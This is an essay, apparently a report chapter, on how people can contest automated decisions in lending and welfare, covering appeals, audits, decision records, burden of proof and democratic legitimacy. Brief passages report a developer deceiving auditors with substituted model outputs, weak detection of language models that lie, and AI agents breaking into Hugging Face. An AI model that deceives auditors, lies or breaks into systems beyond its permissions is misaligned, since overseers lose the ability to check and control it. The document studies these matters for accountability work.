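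An appeal also depends on whether the reviewer is willing to disagree with the software. Thomas Dratsch and his colleagues (2023) tested this with 27 radiologists, who graded mammograms after seeing a suggestion that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made some suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. All of them could see the image, so they had the information they needed to notice the error.

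More encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about possible child neglect see a risk score for each family. A technical fault once caused the software to miscalculate some scores. Maria De-Arteaga and her colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault and overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. The staff also had information from the caller and from county records, which presumably helped them see when a score made no sense.

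People also may not defer to software more than they defer to each other. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants; the last group were civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. A reviewer might therefore be just as reluctant to overrule a colleague, so replacing the model with a loan officer might not make appeals work better.

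These studies tested people making a decision for the first time, whereas a reviewer on appeal knows that somebody objects and often has new documents to read. The high reversal rates in Medicare Advantage and on Facebook show that such reviewers do not simply repeat the original decision, but not that they reverse the right ones. Meta took a median of 0.9 hours to decide a complaint, including any wait, which leaves little time for a difficult case. A lender could test its reviewers by secretly adding to their queue some refusals it knows are wrong and counting how many they catch.

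### Feeling fairly treated

Researchers have more often studied whether a right to contest makes people feel that a decision was fair. In 2023, Mireia Yurrita and her colleagues asked 267 people online to judge descriptions of automated loan decisions. The descriptions varied in whether the applicant got an explanation, whether the applicant could appeal, whether a human oversaw the process, and how much was at stake. Explanations raised ratings of how well the lender had informed the applicant, and a right to appeal raised ratings of the procedure. Both ratings contributed to how fair people found the decision overall.

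Human oversight had no clear effect in that experiment. But if about half of the participants read a version with oversight, a study of this size would often miss an effect smaller than about a third of a standard deviation, so oversight may still matter somewhat. In later research, Yurrita Semperena found that human involvement made decisions seem fairer, though the effect depended on who the human was, what type of model they used and where the data came from. Yurrita Semperena concludes that human intervention should mean more than having a person make the final decision.

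An appeal does not always have this effect. Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios (2020) tested several ways of letting people contest a social media platform's decision. Compared with having no appeal, none made the decision seem fairer or more trustworthy, or gave people a stronger sense of control. This may be because many participants used their written appeals to object to the platform's goals, its inconsistency or the use of automation, which a reviewer who can only restore a post cannot address. The participants in the loan study, by contrast, only read that an appeal existed.

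People's sense of fairness also depends on whether they win. In an experiment by Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu (2020), people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and this effect was larger than the effect of being told that the algorithm was heavily biased against some groups. An applicant who gets her loan may therefore be satisfied with a model that wrongly refuses many others.

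None of these experiments measured whether appeals corrected errors, and an organisation could easily improve how people rate its procedure without correcting more errors, or the reverse. A lender could send every refused applicant a clear letter and a polite invitation to appeal, then have its reviewers uphold every refusal. Applicants might rate this procedure highly before they used it. Another lender could review a random 1,000 refusals every month, find that its model misclassifies rent as gambling, and approve everyone affected without telling them about the error. Those applicants would get their loans, but some might still reasonably think that the lender should have heard from them first.

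## What others can check on behalf of affected people

Reviewing a single refusal can't show a lender whether its model treats a whole group unfairly. Suppose the lender approves 60% of salaried applicants but only 50% of delivery riders who are just as likely to repay. Each refused rider gets a letter with a plausible reason, and her own file doesn't show the gap. Somebody comparing the groups with the usual statistical test would need nearly 400 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Appeals also come too late for some harms, such as the loss of a home. Other people therefore need to examine many cases together, and some of them need to check the system before it decides anything.

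### Auditors with access to the model

An independent auditor can run thousands of applications through a model and compare the results for different groups. The measured rates can reduce some of the applicant's uncertainty. Lenders often resist giving auditors access because it could expose trade secrets and customers' data.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much access an auditor needs. They built 1,650 small models with varying gaps between their average predictions for two groups, then trained a program to estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries. With a reasonably large auditing program, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Seeing the models' inner workings cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between averages of a model's outputs, so the auditor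 mainly needs many outputs. A lender could keep its model's inner workings secret and still allow a useful audit of this kind.

That assumes the lender answers honestly. In another test, the developer sometimes passed off the model's response to a different input as its response to the auditor's query. An auditing program given only the yes-or-no decisions did no better than guessing. Given one honest and one substituted answer, a program that also had access to the raw score and every inner layer would have picked out the substitute an average of about 69% of the time. These were toy models with five inputs, so the figures won't carry over to a real lending model. But an auditor who doubts the lender's honesty needs more access, ideally including a copy of the model to run independently.

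Audits are less likely to catch faults that nobody has thought of. Goyal and colleagues also trained programs to detect when language models lie. The programs rated a lie as more suspect than an honest answer 99% of the time on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 67% of the time on other kinds. An auditor who checks for race and sex discrimination may similarly miss that the model classifies rent as gambling. Even with full access, an auditor cannot tell which refused applicants would have repaid.

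New York City's experience shows how a legal duty to audit can fail. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits cover only race and gender. Its investigators looked at 391 employers and found 18 published audits. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit doesn't prove a breach. In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had checked 32 companies and found one apparent breach, while state auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) adds that the law's definition of independence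 covers the auditor's ties to the company but not the quality of the evidence the company supplies.

An auditor also has to know that a system exists. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Independent audits of public systems in use are still rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) describes one that followed five years of decisions through a public employment agency's whole recruitment process. That approach covers what the organisation does with a model's outputs, which a test of the model alone would miss.

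### Groups that pool their complaints

A union or consumer group usually can't see the model, but it can collect hundreds of refusal letters. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of how organisations came to abandon algorithms, describes campaigns in which people donated their data, which gave auditors evidence about whole populations. If 60 tenants send in records that list their rent as gambling, the group has found a fault that nobody at the lender had thought of. Pooled complaints are less useful for estimating how common a fault is, because people with a grievance are more likely to take part.

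Taking such a case to court is harder. Perry Keller and Archie Drake, in Verfassungsblog's *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making* (2022), point out that courts mostly deal with harm to particular people, so they struggle with a system that harms many people slightly. A group must also show that it is entitled to sue, and few groups can afford a lawsuit. Critics add that these groups appoint themselves. That complaint has less force against a riders' union, whose members can vote its leaders out, than against a campaign that works with a profit-seeking law firm.

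A regulator can demand records from every lender, but only if it chooses to. American regulators used to look for *disparate impact*, where a neutral-looking policy falls more heavily on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Legal 500's *CFPB Releases Annual Fair Lending Report For 2025* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has abandoned this approach, closed every open investigation that relied on it and removed the test from Regulation B. The Bureau now concentrates on intentional discrimination with identifiable victims, an approach poorly suited to models that are unfair unintentionally. According to Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission announced in August 2026 that it would not pursue disparate impact claims either, while 14 state attorneys general reaffirmed their commitment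 to them. Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reports that Illinois has enacted its own standard for credit and that a fair housing group is challenging the federal rule in court. The Bureau has also stopped publishing consumers' accounts of their complaints, which makes it harder for outsiders to find patterns.

Delivery riders are not a protected group, so even the old test would have helped them only if the burden fell mainly on a protected group, such as one ethnic group.

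### Objections before anyone is harmed

People who object before a launch can see the plans and perhaps a risk assessment, but no results, so they can't say how often the system will go wrong. They may still know a good deal about how it could go wrong. For example, riders could tell the lender that delivery apps pay on irregular days and refund fuel separately, so a model might count the refunds as income.

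Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a "right to AI" that would let communities help set a system's goals, data and acceptable risks, not just correct its outputs afterwards. They borrow Sherry Arnstein's *ladder of citizen participation*, which runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top, and note that AI developers rarely get beyond informing or consulting people. They also warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation invites people to take part but gives them no real power. Riders who explain their pay to the lender reduce its ignorance, but they gain little control over its system unless they can also delay the launch or change the design.

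### Who has to prove what

When evidence is limited, the result can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the law allows at most 5% of an agency's benefit suspensions to be wrongful, and a check of 100 random suspensions finds 3 that are. The true rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 8.5%. On this evidence, claimants would lose if they had to prove that the rate is above 5%, and the agency would lose if it had to prove that it isn't. If the agency had checked 1,000 random suspensions and found 30 wrongful ones, the range would be about 2.0% to 4.3%, and the agency would win whoever had the burden of proof.

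The agency chose the system, holds the records and can pay for the larger sample, so it makes sense to put the burden there. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) adds another reason. It treats public agencies and private firms as agents of the public when their systems affect people's rights, because the public sees the outputs but not the judgments and compromises behind them. Since the public can't watch these agents work, it can reasonably demand an account from them. This argument is more convincing for a benefits agency than for a lender, which mainly works for its owners, although discrimination and consumer law also give lenders duties to the public.

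A Dutch court came close to this reasoning in 2020, when civil rights groups challenged SyRI, a government system for finding possible welfare fraud. The government would not disclose the risk model, so the court could not check the government's claims about it. The court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not verify how the system worked. The claimants did not have to show how many people SyRI had wrongly flagged.

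Shifting the burden of proof to an agency gives it a reason to measure its errors, but it may measure the wrong thing, such as the average error rate when the rate among riders is much higher. Requiring proof that a system is safe could also block nearly any system, as the strong precautionary principle would. It would be fairer to make the agency show that the new system is no worse than its caseworkers for the group the system treats worst. The agency would then have to measure its caseworkers' errors too.

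### What a record of the refusal must contain

Nobody can check a decision properly without an adequate record of it. A lender usually keeps the applicant's data and the outcome, but may not record how the data led to the outcome. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) calls a record sufficient if it is true and a reader with only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, tell what people may rely on it for, work it out again (or see why that is impossible), and challenge it. Brandes argues that such a record must answer ten questions, which the table answers for the car loan.

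| Question | The lender's record |
|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | The vendor's model put the risk of default at 14% and recommended refusal |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | Her pay is irregular, and nobody has measured the model's error rate for such applicants |
| What material did the lender use? | Her form, credit file and two years of bank transactions, as they stood that day |
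| Who or what decided? | A named loan officer, who followed the recommendation |
| Under which rule, and how did the lender apply it? | Refuse if the risk is above 10%; 14% is above 10% |
| What was the result, and how far does it extend? | Refusal of this £8,000 application only |
| What does the result not establish? | That she would default, or that other lenders should refuse her |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | The transaction codes are correct, and the model has no known fault that affects her |
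| Can anyone work it out again? | Yes, by running the stored version of the model on the stored data |
| Where and on what grounds can she challenge it? | Wrong data, missing facts or a misapplied rule; a named reviewer, with a deadline |

The statement of what the refusal doesn't establish matters because other lenders may see the refusal on her file and take it as proof that she is a bad borrower. The date of the record matters too, because it shows which reasons the lender gave at the time. In American administrative law, an agency may later explain the reasons it gave for a decision more fully but may not add new ones. The same rule would stop a lender from switching to a different reason once she had disproved the first.

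Software can check whether a record is complete, but not whether it is true. Brandes made 164 damaged versions of three invented records. An existing format's built-in check caught all 51 with a missing section and none of the other 113, and it accepted a record in which every answer was blank. Stricter checks caught the blanks but still passed a record that falsely described a divided vote as unanimous. To catch a false statement like that, someone has to compare the record with one that the decision maker doesn't control, such as the bank's own copy of the applicant's transactions. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* notes that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs but does not require the logs to show whether anyone has altered them.

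Brandes also wrote a truthful record of a decision that misapplied the rule it was based on, and a reader could find the mistake by repeating the steps. An applicant who wants to appeal needs a truthful record like this to see where the lender went wrong.

Real records often contain much less. Brandes examined 25 statements from 25 online platforms in the EU's public database, where platforms explain why they restricted content. None included instructions for challenging the decision, and 18 lacked a written explanation of why the item fell under the rule. One had "VIDE", French for "empty", in a required field. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked its grades. Affected users get a separate notice, which must explain how to appeal, so the sample shows only how little outsiders can learn from these statements.

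### When it is reasonable to trust the experts

Most people can't understand an audit of a credit model or a vaccine trial, yet they sensibly rely on vaccines. Perhaps they could rely on an auditor's assurance in the same way.

People who trust a vaccine rely on more than the word of a single scientist. A regulator has examined the trial data, other researchers can repeat the work and build their reputations by finding mistakes, and doctors go on reporting side effects for years. A layperson can know that these checks exist without understanding immunology. A lender, by contrast, may choose and pay its own auditor. Nobody else can repeat the audit if the model is secret, and the vendor may change the model a month later.

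A lender can also commission several audits and publish the best one. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021) warns that auditing is open to "p-hacking", in which researchers run many analyses and report only the ones that give the result they want. If a faulty model has a 20% chance of passing any one test by luck, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. Auditors can prevent this by announcing their tests in advance and publishing all the results.

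Competent investigators may also work under terms that limit what they can find. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, they spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let the company remove non-public information from their report. Readers can learn a lot from such an investigation, but they can't assume that nothing was wrong in areas the report doesn't cover.

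An applicant can check some of the conditions for trust without any technical knowledge. She can ask who chose the auditor, whether the auditor was free to publish unfavorable findings, whether a second auditor reached the same result, and whether the tests covered people like her and the current version of the model. Relying on experts is compatible with the publicity requirement in Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), which does not call for a detailed technical account of how a model works. She should put less weight on a promise that a human oversees every decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that such promises help justify flawed systems, because the overseers do not reliably correct them.

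### Who may set the terms

An auditor may establish that 4% of suspensions are wrongful, but technical evidence alone can't settle whether 4% is too many. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) considers a bank that refuses a customer and explains its scoring model, but the customer rejects the standards behind the explanation. If the bank's standards always prevail, its duty to explain itself becomes a formality, but if the customer's always prevail, anyone can block even a sound system. Binns proposes settling such disputes by *public reason*, an idea associated with Rawls, which requires people to justify the rules they impose on each other by principles that every reasonable person could accept.

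Some lenders have judged applicants by how fast they scroll through a website and whether they use capital letters correctly. Under public reason, a lender would have to show that reasonable applicants could accept such a correlation as grounds for refusing someone, not just that it works. Public reason also limits complaints. If landlords used to favour members of one religion, those members can't object when a fairer model stops favouring them. If a decision maker can say only that a neural network produced the result, Binns thinks we may decide that its justification fails by default.

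Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that public reason can settle most of the questions that automated systems raise. Rawls meant it for the essentials of a constitution, on which people share enough principles to reach an answer. Designers must decide much more detailed questions, such as how many harmless defendants a court may detain to prevent one crime. Stone and Mittelstadt make exceptions for systems that have become part of society's basic structure and for groups whose members already share many beliefs. Their doubts are right about thresholds, because a reasonable person could defend either the lender's 10% or the 28% that gives the applicant's losses equal weight. But public reason can still rule out some practices, such as lowering credit scores for donations to a church, which a lender could not defend in terms everyone could accept, whatever threshold it uses.

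Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about *democratic authorisation*. On this view, power is objectionable because some people decide for others who have no equal say, not because it limits freedom, which any shared rules do. Democracy answers this objection by giving everyone equal influence. Millions of borrowers can't vote on every model, but they can elect representatives, hold them to their policies and vote them out. Voters don't need to be experts either. Legislatures authorise insurers to set premiums and forbid some forms of discrimination, but don't set the premiums themselves. A legislature could similarly decide whose losses a lender must count and which data it may use, and leave the modelling to specialists. Rich people and large firms have more influence than others in every real democracy, so Stone and Mittelstadt treat this kind of legitimacy as a matter of degree.

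Voters know no more about a new model's error rate than an applicant does when she signs a form, but they don't have to predict it, because they can change the law once they learn more. Under democratic authorisation, though, a majority can approve a system whose errors fall on a small minority. Stone and Mittelstadt concede that equal influence doesn't guarantee fair results, so riders would still need audits and appeals.

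A company can't authorise itself by copying public institutions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* gives the example of Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews some of the company's decisions about posts. The board may make those decisions less arbitrary, but it can't justify Meta having so much power over public speech. The article is about whether the public accepts power as rightful, but the same objection applies to whether a company is morally entitled to that power.

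People are also uncertain about values. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) discusses the constraints that developers build into AI systems, such as a rule that an assistant must refuse to buy meat. If we knew which constraints were correct, we could justify them by showing that they are correct. We don't know, and we aren't sure that there is a single correct answer. Steingrüber and Baum call this a justificatory gap. A political justification might fill it, because the constraints would be acceptable if the people they affect had a say in them.

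Steingrüber and Baum find several problems with this solution. A user who can easily switch to another assistant isn't being coerced, so there may be nothing to justify. A democratic procedure rests on values such as equality, and can't justify them by putting them to a vote. If the procedure requires everyone's agreement, people may agree on too little to govern the system. Experts also have their own methods for acting on uncertain values, such as weighting each moral view by how likely it is to be right. They conclude that either experts or the public alone may not be enough, and suggest combining them, with safeguards against monopoly.

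When ten lenders share one vendor's model, a borrower can't easily switch to a lender that doesn't use it, so the vendor's choices need political justification much more than the assistant's do.

### Declining to automate, or starting small

Stone and Mittelstadt also point out that having ways to make a system legitimate doesn't oblige anyone to use them, and that abolishing the system will often be more appropriate. An agency that can't measure a system's errors or justify the system to the people it affects can keep its caseworkers instead, though it may not know their error rate either.

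An agency can also start with a small trial. Suppose a new system will ruin either nobody or 1 claimant in 1,000, and nobody knows which. If the agency launches it for all its million claimants, it may ruin about 1,000 people before anyone stops it. If the agency starts with 5,000 claimants, a harmful system would ruin about 5, with a 99% chance of ruining at least one and so revealing the danger. This argument works even if nobody can say how likely the system is to be harmful.

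The agency should still avoid ruining even five people if it can. It could first run the system alongside the caseworkers, without affecting anyone's payments, and investigate each case where they disagree. A lender can't learn about its refusals this way, because it has to make a loan to find out whether someone repays. It could approve 500 randomly chosen applicants whom the model would refuse at a 14% risk of default. If the model is right about them, the lender will lose an average of £320 on each, or £160,000 in all, and about 70 borrowers will end up with debts they can't repay. But without a trial like this, the lender can't directly measure how many of those refusals are mistakes.

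Small trials provide little evidence about the effects of later changes, such as a recession or new transaction codes. They are also reversible only while the old system still exists. If the agency dismisses its caseworkers halfway through, it can't go back, however few claimants took part.

A decision maker can also automate only the parts it has grounds to trust. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies this to kidneys from deceased donors. Its model is made of readable rules, so doctors could review 113 rules instead of 21,574 individual organs. In a trial review, a language model recommended keeping 62 of the rules for automatic use, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for 8. Because a language model did the reviewing, the trial demonstrates the method but doesn't show that the sorting was correct. A lender could similarly let its model decide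 about salaried applicants, for whom it has a long record, and leave delivery riders to a loan officer until it has a long record for them too.
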